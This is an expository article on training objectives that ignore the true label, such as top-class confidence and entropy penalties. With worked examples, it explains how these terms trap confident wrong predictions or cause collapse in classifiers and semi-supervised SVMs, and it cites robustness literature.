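# Training objectives that ignore the true label: how they settle on confident wrong predictions, and why the starting point matters

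## Labels, margins and two meanings of robustness

In machine learning, a label-free term is a part of a training objective that depends on a model's outputs but not on the correct answer. Ordinary training compares each prediction with a label, the answer that a person or another trusted source has attached to the example. A label-free term instead rewards a property of the prediction itself, such as high confidence, or an output that stays the same when the input changes slightly. Engineers use such terms to make image classifiers harder to fool, to adapt classifiers to unlabelled data, and to train language models on questions without an answer key. Wrong predictions can have these properties too, so a label-free term can entrench mistakes.

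### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score, or logit, for each class and predicting the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a network gives a photograph the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, it predicts cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

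A supervised loss measures how badly a prediction misses the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. The photograph shows a dog, so the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. If it had shown a cat, the loss would have been 0.41. Lowering the cross-entropy raises the probability of the true class. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that the shared denominator in the softmax then forces the other probabilities down.

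Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It computes the gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with each adjustable number, and takes a small step in the opposite direction, over and over. For softmax with cross-entropy the gradient with respect to the scores is very simple. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) derives it as prediction minus label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. One step of size 1 on the scores in the example already corrects the mistake:

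| Class | Score | Probability | Label | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The label does all the steering here. It makes the dog entry negative, and that sign is what pushes the dog score up while the other two fall. (In a real network gradient descent changes the parameters, the network's internal weights, and the scores move as a result.)

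### Local minima and basins

Cross-entropy is convex as a function of the three scores alone, so gradient descent drives the probability of dog towards 1 from any starting scores. It is generally not convex as a function of a deep network's parameters, and it may have local minima. A local minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss, even though a lower point may exist elsewhere. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that gradient descent provably reaches the lowest point for certain very wide networks, but in general can get stuck in a higher local minimum or at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions.

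This happens even in tiny networks. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) traces several descent paths across one loss surface. One path began at a loss of about 0.5, dropped quickly to a trench at about 0.25 and stayed there because a barrier separated the trench from the well where the loss is zero. Another began at about 0.48, passed a ridge and reached the well.

The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which training ends in that minimum. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026) states this definition for local search, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring candidate, and the idea carries over to gradient descent. For example, the curve (w² − 1)² has minima at w = 1 and w = −1, and gradient descent with small steps reaches the one with the same sign as the starting value. For a small neural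 model with a similar split between two basins, *Get rich quick* (2024) derives the exact border. Training that starts exactly on that border leads to a saddle point rather than either minimum.

### Perturbations and margins

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. The altered input must stay within a distance ε of the original, and ε is called the attacker's budget. For images, a common budget lets every colour value change by up to 8/255 of its full range. The standard defence is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget and then takes a training step on the perturbed input with its true label.

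Defending models against attack works only partly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On average, the models correctly classify 87.5% of unaltered images and 53.4% of attacked images. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% and 75.3%, respectively.

A prediction's margin is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, so no perturbation shorter than the margin can change the prediction. A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, predicts the sign of w·x + b, and its margin at x is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), w·x + b is 8 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the margin is 1.6. This is the unsigned margin, which doesn't depend on the true class. The signed margin drops the absolute value and multiplies by the label, so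 it is 1.6 if the true class is +1 and −1.6 if it is −1. Training that increases the signed margin moves a misclassified point towards the boundary and eventually across it, whereas training that increases the unsigned margin moves the point further into the wrong class.

### What "robust" can mean

The word "robust" covers two properties, both defined in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024). A classifier is adversarially robust within a ball around an input if it gives the same output at every point of the ball. It is robustly correct if that output is also the true label. "Stable" is a less loaded word for the first property. Checking stability requires only the classifier and the input, while checking robust correctness also requires the true label.

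Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted definitions of adversarial risk by what each one compares with the prediction at the perturbed input x′. Prediction-change risk compares it with the prediction at the original input x, corrupted-instance risk with the true label of x, and error-region risk with the true label of x′. Only prediction-change risk doesn't use a true label. It agrees with error-region risk if the classifier was right at x and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Small changes to a photograph usually don't change its true label, so the assumption more likely to fail is that the classifier was right at x.

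Without those assumptions, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues worked this out for rules that answer yes only if every bit on some list is on, with inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of bits. Suppose a learned rule lists 20 bits where the true rule lists 2. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, so the rule looks very robust. But the attacker needs at most 3 flips on average to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong. When the two true bits are among the 20, switching both on makes the correct answer yes, but the learned rule almost always still answers no, so it is wrong because its prediction did not change.

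In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball". It depends on the true label despite its name, because it compares every output in the ball with the true label at the centre. They prefer the error-region definition. For a parity rule, where the label depends on whether a count of bits is odd or even, flipping one relevant bit changes the true label, so corrupted-instance risk gives even a perfect classifier the worst possible score.

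*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a classifier that is perfectly stable but wrong half the time. The paper splits robust error, the chance that some perturbation within the budget ε yields a wrong prediction, into two parts. Natural error is the error on unperturbed inputs, and boundary error comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie too close to its decision boundary. In the example, inputs are spread along a line, and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has zero natural error, but every input is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has no boundary, so its robust error is only its natural error of 50%.

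### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

For a deep network, computing the exact margin is impractical, so researchers prove lower bounds on it. A certified radius is a distance within which, provably, no perturbation changes the prediction. Randomized smoothing is the method that made such proofs feasible for large image classifiers. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class comes out with probability pA under the noise and the runner-up with probability pB, the smoothed prediction is constant within the radius

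R = (s/2)[Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice nobody knows pA exactly, and the method substitutes a lower bound that it estimates from the noisy samples.

With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = sΦ⁻¹(pA). If s = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The proof is based on the worst network compatible with these numbers, in which a perturbation of length d lowers the top class's probability to Φ(1.28 − d/s). This probability is still about 0.75 at d = 0.3 and reaches one half at about d = 0.64, where the guarantee ends.

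This calculation does not use the true label. If class A is wrong, the radius is still 0.64, and it certifies that the prediction stays wrong throughout the ball. Cohen and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose prediction is both correct and provably stable at a given radius. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they reached 49% at radius 0.5. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) instead defines the robust radius as zero wherever the prediction is wrong.

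Counting wrong predictions as zero doesn't fully solve the measurement problem. Average certified radius, a popular score, does this, yet Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always outputs the same class can score arbitrarily high, given enough noise samples. In one example with two equally common classes, s = 1 and 200 samples per input, the constant classifier scores 0.913, while a classifier that picks the right class with probability 0.9 under noise, on every input, scores 0.909.

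### Three signals that need no label

Label-free training signals come in three main kinds.

**Top-class terms** reward a model for increasing its confidence in the class it currently ranks first, or the margin around that class. In the photograph example, that class is cat, with a probability of 0.665, and the term rewards raising that probability. The certified radius becomes a top-class term if training maximises it without checking whether the prediction is correct.

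**Consistency terms** penalise differences between the outputs on an input and on a perturbed copy. If the copy of the photograph gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about 0.06. The divergence is zero when the two outputs match, including when both give cat the highest probability.

**Pseudo-labels** are the model's own predictions that training treats as true labels. With "cat" as the pseudo-label, the cross-entropy in the example is 0.41 instead of 1.41. Some methods take the pseudo-labels from an earlier model and keep them fixed, while others update them during training.

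People want these signals partly because they separate stability from accuracy. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, bound the robust error by the ordinary error plus the chance that some perturbation changes the prediction. The second term needs no labels, so training on unlabelled images can reduce it. This sum is only an upper bound, whereas the split by Zhang and colleagues is exact because its boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier gets right. The label-free term also counts unstable mistakes, so training can lower it by making those mistakes stable, without reducing the robust error.

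The other reason is that robustness seems to need far more examples than plain accuracy does, and labels cost money. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, trained on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images and reached 32.5% accuracy under attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%. With true labels for all the images, it was 55.5%, only 1.4 percentage points higher.

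A few labels still matter a great deal. Zhai and colleagues study two overlapping clouds of points, one per class, centred on opposite sides of the origin. Their method first finds the direction along which the unlabelled points spread out most, which amounts to maximising the confidence of a linear classifier. This identifies the line through the two centres but not which end belongs to which class. A single labelled point determines that, and with enough unlabelled data the classifier then has a robust error of at most 1%. If the classifier's sign is reversed, the margins stay the same size, but at least 99% of the predictions are wrong.

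Pseudo-labels similarly depend on what the model already gets right. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) shows that unlabelled data alone can boost robustness if the classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the classifier makes even a few mistakes, the procedure needs a stronger learning algorithm that can tolerate wrong labels.

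## How a reward for the top class traps a wrong prediction

The photograph of the dog shows how a top-class term goes wrong, even without the fox as a class. The network now chooses only between cat and dog, and the scores are still 2 for cat and 1 for dog. We define z as the true class's score minus the other class's score, which is −1 here. With two classes, the softmax depends only on this difference, and the probability of the true class is p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), or 0.269 for the photograph. The prediction is right if z is positive and wrong if z is negative.

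In these terms the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)), with natural logarithms throughout. The top-class term is minus the logarithm of the larger of the two probabilities. It has the same formula with |z| in place of z, and the absolute value is where the label drops out. Training on both, with a weight λ on the label-free term, lowers

L(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) + λ·log(1 + e^(−|z|)).

### The slope on each side of the boundary

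The cross-entropy has slope p − 1. This is negative for every z, so gradient descent on the cross-entropy alone always raises z. The slope of the top-class term depends on which class leads. It is λ(p − 1) when the true class leads and λp when the other class does. At z = 0 it jumps from +λ/2 to −λ/2, which gives the curve a sharp peak at the decision boundary. Descent on this term therefore raises z for a correct prediction and lowers it for a wrong one. (The unsigned distance to the decision boundary has the same flaw, which is why Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use a signed version.)

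On the wrong side the two slopes add up to

L′(z) = (1 + λ)p − 1,

which is zero at p = 1/(1 + λ), or z = −ln λ. If λ is 1 or less, that point isn't on the wrong side at all. The slope stays negative up to the boundary, and every mistake eventually recovers. If λ is above 1, the point is on the wrong side, with a negative slope below it and a positive slope above it, so it is a local minimum.

When λ = 4, the loss has a local minimum at p = 0.2, where the wrong class has 80% of the probability and the loss is −ln 0.2 − 4 ln 0.8, or about 2.50. To reach the correct side, z would have to pass 0, where the loss is 5 ln 2, or about 3.47, before falling towards 0 beyond the boundary. The photograph starts at p = 0.269. With a step of size 1, the cross-entropy pushes z up by 0.731 and the top-class term pushes it down by 4 × 0.269 = 1.076, so z moves from −1 to −1.34. The dog's probability drops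 to 0.207, and the next step takes it to 0.201.

If an example starts with a worse mistake, with only 5% on the true class, that probability rises to the same 20% and stops. The predicted class never changes, even though the loss falls steadily from 3.20 to 2.50 and the true class's probability quadruples. Anyone who watched only those two numbers would think that training was going well.

The downward push, λp, is strongest just short of the boundary. At 49% on the true class, a slight increase would correct the prediction, but the top-class term pushes down with a force of 1.96 while the cross-entropy pushes up with 0.51. As the model becomes more confident in the wrong class, p shrinks, the downward push fades to zero and the cross-entropy's push approaches 1, so the trap sits at a finite confidence.

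Without the cross-entropy, the wrong prediction no longer settles at 80%. The slope on the wrong side is then λp, which is always positive, so z falls toward minus infinity. It falls more and more slowly as p shrinks, and the loss tends to 0. For a correct prediction, the same term pushes z toward plus infinity, and the loss also tends to 0.

### The same loss as a mixed label

Combining the two terms into a single target makes the trap easier to see. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) proposed hard bootstrapping for training on unreliable labels. Its target gives weight β to the supplied label and 1 − β to the model's current top class, and the loss is the cross-entropy against this mixture. Dividing this loss by β gives L with λ = (1 − β)/β, so λ = 4 corresponds to β = 0.2. For the photograph, the target is then 20% dog and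 80% cat. Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the prediction matches the target, so the resting point is p = 0.2.

The threshold is at λ = 1 because β is 0.5 there, which gives the label half the weight in the target. If the label has more than half, matching the target makes "dog" the top class, and from then on the whole target is "dog". If it has less than half, the model can match the target without changing its top class.

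Reed and colleagues wanted this resistance because, in their setting, the label may be wrong. If an annotator has called a dog a cat, a model that correctly ranks "dog" first can keep that prediction despite the label. But the same arithmetic can also preserve a wrong prediction when the label is right, and Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about labels risks "a delusional agent".

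The top-class term also appears on its own in the literature on noisy labels. In *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise*, Hashmi, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023) add a term equal to the smallest −log pᵢ over all classes i, which with two classes is log(1 + e^(−|z|)). They describe the aim as a prediction close to 1 for the correct class, but the term reaches its minimum when any class, correct or not, has probability 1.

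Their schedule keeps the danger small at first. On CIFAR-10, the weight starts at about 0.00003 and grows by 11% per epoch (one pass through the training data). It passes 1 after about 100 of the 150 epochs, following a long stretch of mostly supervised training. The threshold of 1 may not apply exactly, because their supervised loss first passes the prediction through a model of each annotator's errors. The term can help in such a system. In a test on outlining structures in retinal photographs, adding it raised the overlap with the reference outlines from 75.8% to 92.1%, but on lung scans the overlap rose only from 75.3% to 75.9%.

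### A smoother penalty and a higher threshold

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two classes it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when either class is certain. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, added it to the supervised loss as a penalty of weight λ on unlabelled examples. Here it acts on the photograph instead, beside the cross-entropy.

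The slope of H with respect to z is −zp(1 − p). It also changes sign at z = 0, but it passes smoothly through zero there, so close to the boundary the penalty hardly pushes at all. The slope of the combined loss is

−(1 − p)(1 + λzp),

and it is zero where −zp = 1/λ. On the wrong side, −zp starts from 0 at the boundary, rises to a maximum of about 0.278 at z = −1.28, and falls back towards 0 as the mistake gets more confident. The equation therefore has no solution unless λ is above 1/0.278, or about 3.59. Above that it has two. The one further from the boundary is a local minimum, and the nearer one is the top of the barrier.

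At λ = 5, the minimum is at p = 0.083 and the barrier is at p = 0.367. An example that starts below about 37% on the true class, like the photograph at 26.9%, ends near 8%. One that starts above 37% recovers, even if its initial prediction is wrong, as it is at 40%.

| Label-free term | λ | True class's probability at the trap | Starting probabilities that end there | Loss at the trap | Loss at the barrier |
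|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class | 1 | no trap | none | – | – |
| Top-class | 2 | 33% | below 50% | 1.91 | 2.08 |
| Top-class | 4 | 20% | below 50% | 2.50 | 3.47 |
| Top-class | 10 | 9% | below 50% | 3.35 | 7.62 |
| Entropy | 3 | no trap | none | – | – |
| Entropy | 5 | 8% | below 37% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Entropy | 10 | 3% | below 44% | 4.85 | 7.68 |

The entropy penalty can therefore be given a larger weight before a trap forms, and it doesn't trap wrong predictions that are nearly right. But once a trap exists, the entropy penalty can put more probability on the wrong class. At λ = 10, the true class ends with a probability of 3% under the entropy penalty and 9% under the top-class term.

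The entropy penalty also has a mixed-label version, which Reed and colleagues call soft bootstrapping. The target mixes the label with all of the model's current probabilities instead of its top class alone. By the calculation above, the trap appears once β, the label's share of the target, drops below about 22%. This holds only if the gradient also passes through the target, a coding choice that the loss formula doesn't show. If the program treats the target as a constant during each step, the model's probabilities cancel out of the slope, which becomes −β(1 − p). That is ordinary cross-entropy at reduced strength, and it has no trap at any β above zero.

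### Renaming the classes

The difficulty is more basic for a whole model on unlabelled data than for the single labelled example discussed so far. Swapping the cat and dog scores on every input changes neither label-free term. The same is true for any number of classes, because both terms depend only on the probabilities, not on which class each one belongs to.

Suppose a ten-class classifier is right 90% of the time. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to permute the names of its outputs, and all the resulting classifiers have the same top-class loss and the same entropy. For any single input, one permutation in ten maps the predicted class to the true class, so the average accuracy over all the permutations is exactly 10%, whatever the accuracy of the original. The value of a symmetric term therefore does not indicate which naming is right. The two clouds of points that Zhai and colleagues studied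 are an example with two classes, where reversing the classifier's sign left every margin unchanged.

A flexible network has even more freedom. Both terms are sums over the examples, so it can change the predicted class for one input and leave the others alone. With n inputs and K classes, there are K^n ways to assign classes to inputs, and the label-free loss approaches zero for any of them as long as the network is confident on every input. One of these assignments is "cat" for every input, which a network can produce without using the input at all, by giving the cat score a large constant value. This is collapse, the state in which a model gives nearly the same output whatever the input, and it is an optimal solution for either a top-class term or an entropy penalty.

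Grandvalet and Bengio reach the same conclusion from probability theory. In a model that only estimates the probability of each class given the input, unlabelled examples leave the likelihood unchanged and "convey no information". To learn from them, the modeller has to assume that where the inputs lie is related to their class. Grandvalet and Bengio assume that the classes overlap little.

### Bad search or an indifferent objective

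Only one of these failures is a search problem, though people describe both as a model "stuck" on a wrong answer. In the combined loss with λ = 4, the loss settles at 2.50 for the wrong answer and approaches 0 for the right one. The objective ranks the answers correctly, but gradient descent fails to get from the wrong one to the right one. Anything that gets past the barrier would help, such as restarting from a better point, and so would lowering λ below 1.

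With the label-free term alone, the loss approaches 0 for both the right answer and the wrong one, so neither is a better solution. Even an optimiser that compared every possible setting of the parameters would have no basis for selecting the right answer, and more computing power would not help. Something outside the term has to determine the answer: a label, an assumption about the data, or the state of the model when training began.

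One can tell the cases apart by comparing the training loss at the right answer, if it is known, with the loss at the wrong answer that training found. If the right answer has the lower loss, the search failed. If the losses are equal, the objective does not distinguish between the two answers. If the right answer has the higher loss, which can happen when the objective combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, a better optimiser makes the result worse.

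### What shared parameters change

In a real network nobody adjusts z for one photograph. Gradient descent changes the parameters, and every change for one example also moves the others. To first order, a small step of size η changes z for example i by

−η Σⱼ kᵢⱼ L′(zⱼ),

where kᵢⱼ measures how far the two examples depend on the same parameters. (It is the dot product of the gradients of zᵢ and zⱼ with respect to the parameters.) Let kᵢᵢ be 1. Two similar photographs of dogs typically have a positive k. A dog and a cat that look alike have a negative one, because a change that raises the cat score on both helps one prediction and hurts the other.

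With λ = 4, the photograph at z = −1 moves down at a rate of 0.345 on its own. If we add a second dog that the network classifies correctly with z = 1, both terms push this neighbour up with a combined force of 5 × 0.269 = 1.345. With k = 0.5, half of that reaches the photograph, which then moves towards the boundary at a net rate of 0.328. One such neighbour isn't enough to take it across, because the photograph's own downward rate grows as it approaches the boundary, up to 1.5. If the neighbour stayed at z = 1, the photograph would stop at 33% on the true class. Three such neighbours would supply about 2.0, enough to take it across.

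But the neighbours push less as they become more confident during training. At z = 3 each contributes only 0.12, so it would take 13 of them to do what three did before. A mistake that hasn't crossed by then slides back to a resting point only slightly above 20%. Correct examples therefore help most early in training.

A correctly classified cat that resembles the dog does the opposite. With z = 1 and k = −0.5, it adds 0.672 to the downward push, so the photograph falls at a rate of 1.017 instead of 0.345. The training signal is correct for the cat, but it also pushes the dog photograph down because the network doesn't yet tell the two apart.

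If the label-free term is the only one, right and wrong examples push equally hard at equal confidence, so the outcome depends on how many there are of each. For example, four similar dogs might all have z of size 1, with k = 0.5 between each pair. If three are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets a downward push of 1.076 from itself and an upward push of 1.614 from the others, so it moves towards the correct side. If three are wrong and one is right, the pushes are the same size with the signs reversed, so the right one moves towards the mistake. The term makes similar inputs agree, and the answer they agree on depends on where the group started.

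That is useful if similar inputs really do share a class (the cluster assumption). Grandvalet and Bengio tested what happens when they don't. They applied the cross-entropy only to labelled examples and the entropy penalty only to unlabelled ones, so the labels affected predictions on the unlabelled examples only through the shared parameters. On data from two clusters, one per class, their classifier had an average error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same kind of classifier trained on the labelled examples alone and 10.4% with every label known. They then redefined the classes so that the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. The entropy penalty did no damage there, but only because they chose λ by the classifier's accuracy on held-out labelled examples, and the chosen value was close to zero.

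### A test with exact optimisation

The diagnosis of a "local minimum" is hard to check in a deep network, because nobody can compute the global minimum. For a simpler classifier people have done it. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that has the largest margin. The semi-supervised version also applies the margin to unlabelled points. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yo)² + C* Σ max(0, 1 − |o|)²,

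where o is the classifier's output, w holds its weights, y is the label (+1 or −1), the first sum runs over the labelled points and the second over the unlabelled ones. The unlabelled loss has the familiar shape, with a peak at the boundary and an equal slope down on either side, except that it is flat beyond an output of 1 in either direction. If both losses acted on a single point, a trap would again appear once the label-free weight exceeded the supervised one.

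For a fixed classifier, the best guess at each missing label is the sign of its output, which is a pseudo-label. The task is therefore to choose one of two labels for every unlabelled point and then train an ordinary support vector machine. With 100 unlabelled points there are 2^100 choices. In 2006 Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi, in *Branch and Bound for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, found the best one without trying them all. Their program assigns labels one at a time and builds a tree of partial labellings. Adding a point can only raise the minimum of the objective, so the minimum for a partial labelling is a lower bound for every labelling below it in the tree. Whenever that bound exceeds the objective value of the best complete labelling so far, the program discards the branch.

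They compared the exact solution with five local search methods on two small problems where such methods were known to fail. "Two moons" consists of 100 unlabelled points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. The other is to tell apart three similar toy cars, each photographed from 72 angles, with two labelled pictures per car.

| Method | Two moons: error | Two moons: objective | Cars: error | Cars: objective |
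|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 59.3% | 13.64 | 60.6% | 267.4 |
| Continuation (smooths the objective, then gradually restores it) | 45.7% | 13.25 | 60.6% | 235 |
| Concave–convex procedure (solves a series of convex approximations) | 64% | 39.55 | 47.5% | 588.3 |
| Label switching (swaps pairs of guessed labels) | 66.2% | 20.94 | 55.3% | 341.6 |
| Deterministic annealing (starts from uncertain labels and hardens them) | 34.1% | 46.85 | 48.2% | 611 |
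| Exact search | 0% | 7.81 | 0% | 110.7 |

On both problems the exact solution has by far the lowest objective value and makes no errors. The local methods stopped at solutions with higher objective values, so their errors came from the search. Chapelle and colleagues say that readers should take the exact error rates of the failures only as "failure". Still, three of the five error rates are above 50% on two moons, which has two classes of equal size. Those classifiers would have made fewer errors with their two outputs swapped.

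Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi repeated the comparison with a slightly different set of methods in a later survey, *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines* (2008). The local methods had error rates of 56.6% to 61.6% on the cars and 11% to 68.8% on two moons, compared with 0% for exact search. The survey concludes that poor local minima caused the failures.

That seems right for these two problems, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers fixed the share of points in each class at its true value, which nobody knows in practice, and used all the true labels to tune the other settings. All the methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it is weaker evidence of how well the global minimum would do without that help.

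Across the survey's seven datasets, which include these two, a lower objective often predicted accuracy only weakly. The rank correlation between objective and error ranged from 0.17 on the cars to 0.67 on a set of newsgroup posts. A correlation of 1 means the two always rank solutions in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The continuation method reached some of the lowest objective values, yet its error rate on recordings of nine easily confused spoken letters was 59.8%, compared with 32.7% for a support vector machine that ignored the unlabelled data. Dividing the weight on the unlabelled points by 100 cut the continuation method's error rate to 28.5%, as one would expect if the label-free term had been too strong. This remedy doesn't always work either, since the same change raised the error rate on two moons from 37.7% to 49.8%.

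The letters may have been hard because the method learned each class against all the others, so one side contained many clusters. *A Continuation Method for Semi-Supervised SVMs* (Chapelle, Chi and Zien, 2006) had used it on pairs of classes instead. Its error rate on handwritten digits was 2.9%, compared with 4.6% for gradient descent and 9.2% without unlabelled data. Across the 450 digit tasks, the method that ended with the higher objective often also made more errors.

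Chapelle and colleagues gave the loss on unlabelled points a flat top, so that a point with an output near zero doesn't push the boundary in either direction. The entropy penalty in the worked example behaves similarly, with a slope of zero at the boundary. On the two moons dataset, the flat top cut one method's error rate from 66.4% to 11%. They suggest that it is better to wait for more information before deciding on a point when the classifier is unsure. On the other six datasets, however, the flat top made little difference or did slightly worse.

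Semi-supervised support vector machines also have the problem that no optimiser can fix. Their objective tends to put all the unlabelled points in one class, which Chapelle, Chi and Zien list separately from the local minima. A constant output of 1 has zero loss on the unlabelled points and ‖w‖ = 0. Its only penalty is 4C for each labelled point of the other class, however many unlabelled points there are. A boundary between overlapping clusters adds loss for every unlabelled point that falls near it. With enough unlabelled points, the constant output therefore has the lower objective value.

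The standard fix is to constrain the share of unlabelled points in each class, usually to match the share among the labelled points. Piccialli, Schwiddessen and Sudoso (2023), in *Optimization meets Machine Learning*, found that they needed this constraint even with a much stronger exact method, which handles problems of up to 569 points. They report that without it, even the global minimum isn't guaranteed to have high accuracy. The constraint rules out giving every point the same label, but if the two classes are equally large, it doesn't rule out swapping them. In two moons, only the two labelled points prevent that swap.

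## Margin and radius terms that must know which side an example is on

A robustness term that rewards a large unsigned margin ignores the label, even in supervised training. Some researchers bring the label back in by giving the margin a sign, and others by switching the term off when the prediction is wrong.

### A distance with a sign

Croce and colleagues work with ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its input. Such a network divides the input space into regions and acts as a linear classifier within each one. This makes two distances easy to compute for any input. The first, d_B, is the distance to the edge of the input's region, and the second, d_D, is the distance to the decision boundary of that region's linear classifier. The smaller of the two is the exact margin if it is d_D and a lower bound on the margin if it is d_B.

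After normal training the regions are so small that this bound is useless. The Maximum Margin Regularizer enlarges both distances by adding

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

to the cross-entropy for each training point, where γ_B and γ_D are target distances. Because an unsigned d_D would treat right and wrong points alike, Croce and colleagues use a signed version, which compares the true class's score with the scores of its rivals and is negative when a rival leads.

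For example, a point 0.1 on the wrong side of the boundary, with a target margin of 1, has an unsigned penalty of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This penalty falls to 0.5 if the point moves 0.5 deep into the wrong class, and to zero at a depth of 1. The signed penalty is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. It rises to 1.5 at a depth of 0.5 and falls to 0.9 once the point is 0.1 on the correct side. The signed penalty has the same slope everywhere below the target, so it pushes a point deep in the wrong class toward the correct side as strongly as a point just inside it.

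The d_B part has no sign and depends only on the hidden units, not on which class leads, so it doesn't favour the current prediction. But it widens the region around a misclassified point just as it does around a correctly classified one, which can make the mistake easier to certify.

### Opposite pushes for right and wrong points

*Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) estimates the margin with an attack called DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the input and takes the shortest step to the boundary. For a two-class network with output f, that step is −f∇f/‖∇f‖². DeepFool repeats this until the predicted class changes, and the length of the total perturbation is the estimate. It is differentiable in the network's weights almost everywhere, so gradient descent can enlarge it directly.

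Most attacks treat correctly and incorrectly classified inputs alike. Yan and colleagues point out that this makes sense for fooling a network but not for training one, since the simplest version of their objective would enlarge the perturbation for every training point, including misclassified ones. Their final version divides the perturbation's length by the input's length to get a relative distance t. The penalty is e^(−ct) for a correct prediction and e^(dt) for a wrong one, where c and d are positive constants. Lowering the penalty pushes correctly classified points away from the decision boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it.

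For a misclassified point, the attack always targets the true class, which matters when there are more than two classes. If a photograph of a dog scores 2 for cat, 1.8 for fox and 1 for dog, the nearest boundary is probably the one with fox, and moving the photograph across it would only change the wrong prediction from cat to fox.

With two classes and c = d, the two penalties form a single curve, e^(−cm), where m is the signed relative margin. Splitting the penalty is therefore another way to give the distance a sign. But the exponential also changes the strength of the push, which grows as a misclassified point gets further from the boundary and fades as a correctly classified point does. Yan and colleagues wanted it to fade because, with a linear penalty, a few extremely robust examples dominated training.

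The successor paper, *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019), works out the linear case. With ‖w‖ = 1 and a linear penalty, the regulariser subtracts |w·x + b| for each correctly classified point and adds it for each misclassified one. The total is −Σ y(w·x + b), the negative sum of the signed margins. If the two classes are equally large, b cancels, and the best w points from the centre of one class to the centre of the other.

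Without the split, the sum would be −Σ |w·x + b|, which doesn't contain the labels. Increasing b indefinitely would lower the sum without limit and put every point on the same side of the boundary, so a term meant only to increase the margin would lead to collapse.

Deep Defense worked well in its tests, which started from normally trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it raised a small convolutional network's accuracy from 79.7% to 81.7% and roughly doubled the average relative perturbation DeepFool needed to change a prediction, from 2.6% to 5.3%. On ImageNet, a larger network's accuracy hardly changed (69.64% before, 69.66% after), while the perturbation grew from 0.16% to 0.24%. These figures compare networks before and after Deep Defense, so they don't show how much treating misclassified examples differently contributed.

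### Counting the margin only when the prediction is right

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, exclude misclassified examples from the term instead. They had trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found that the smallest margin kept growing while the average margin shrank. Most of the points were getting closer to the boundary, where an attacker needs only a small perturbation to change the prediction.

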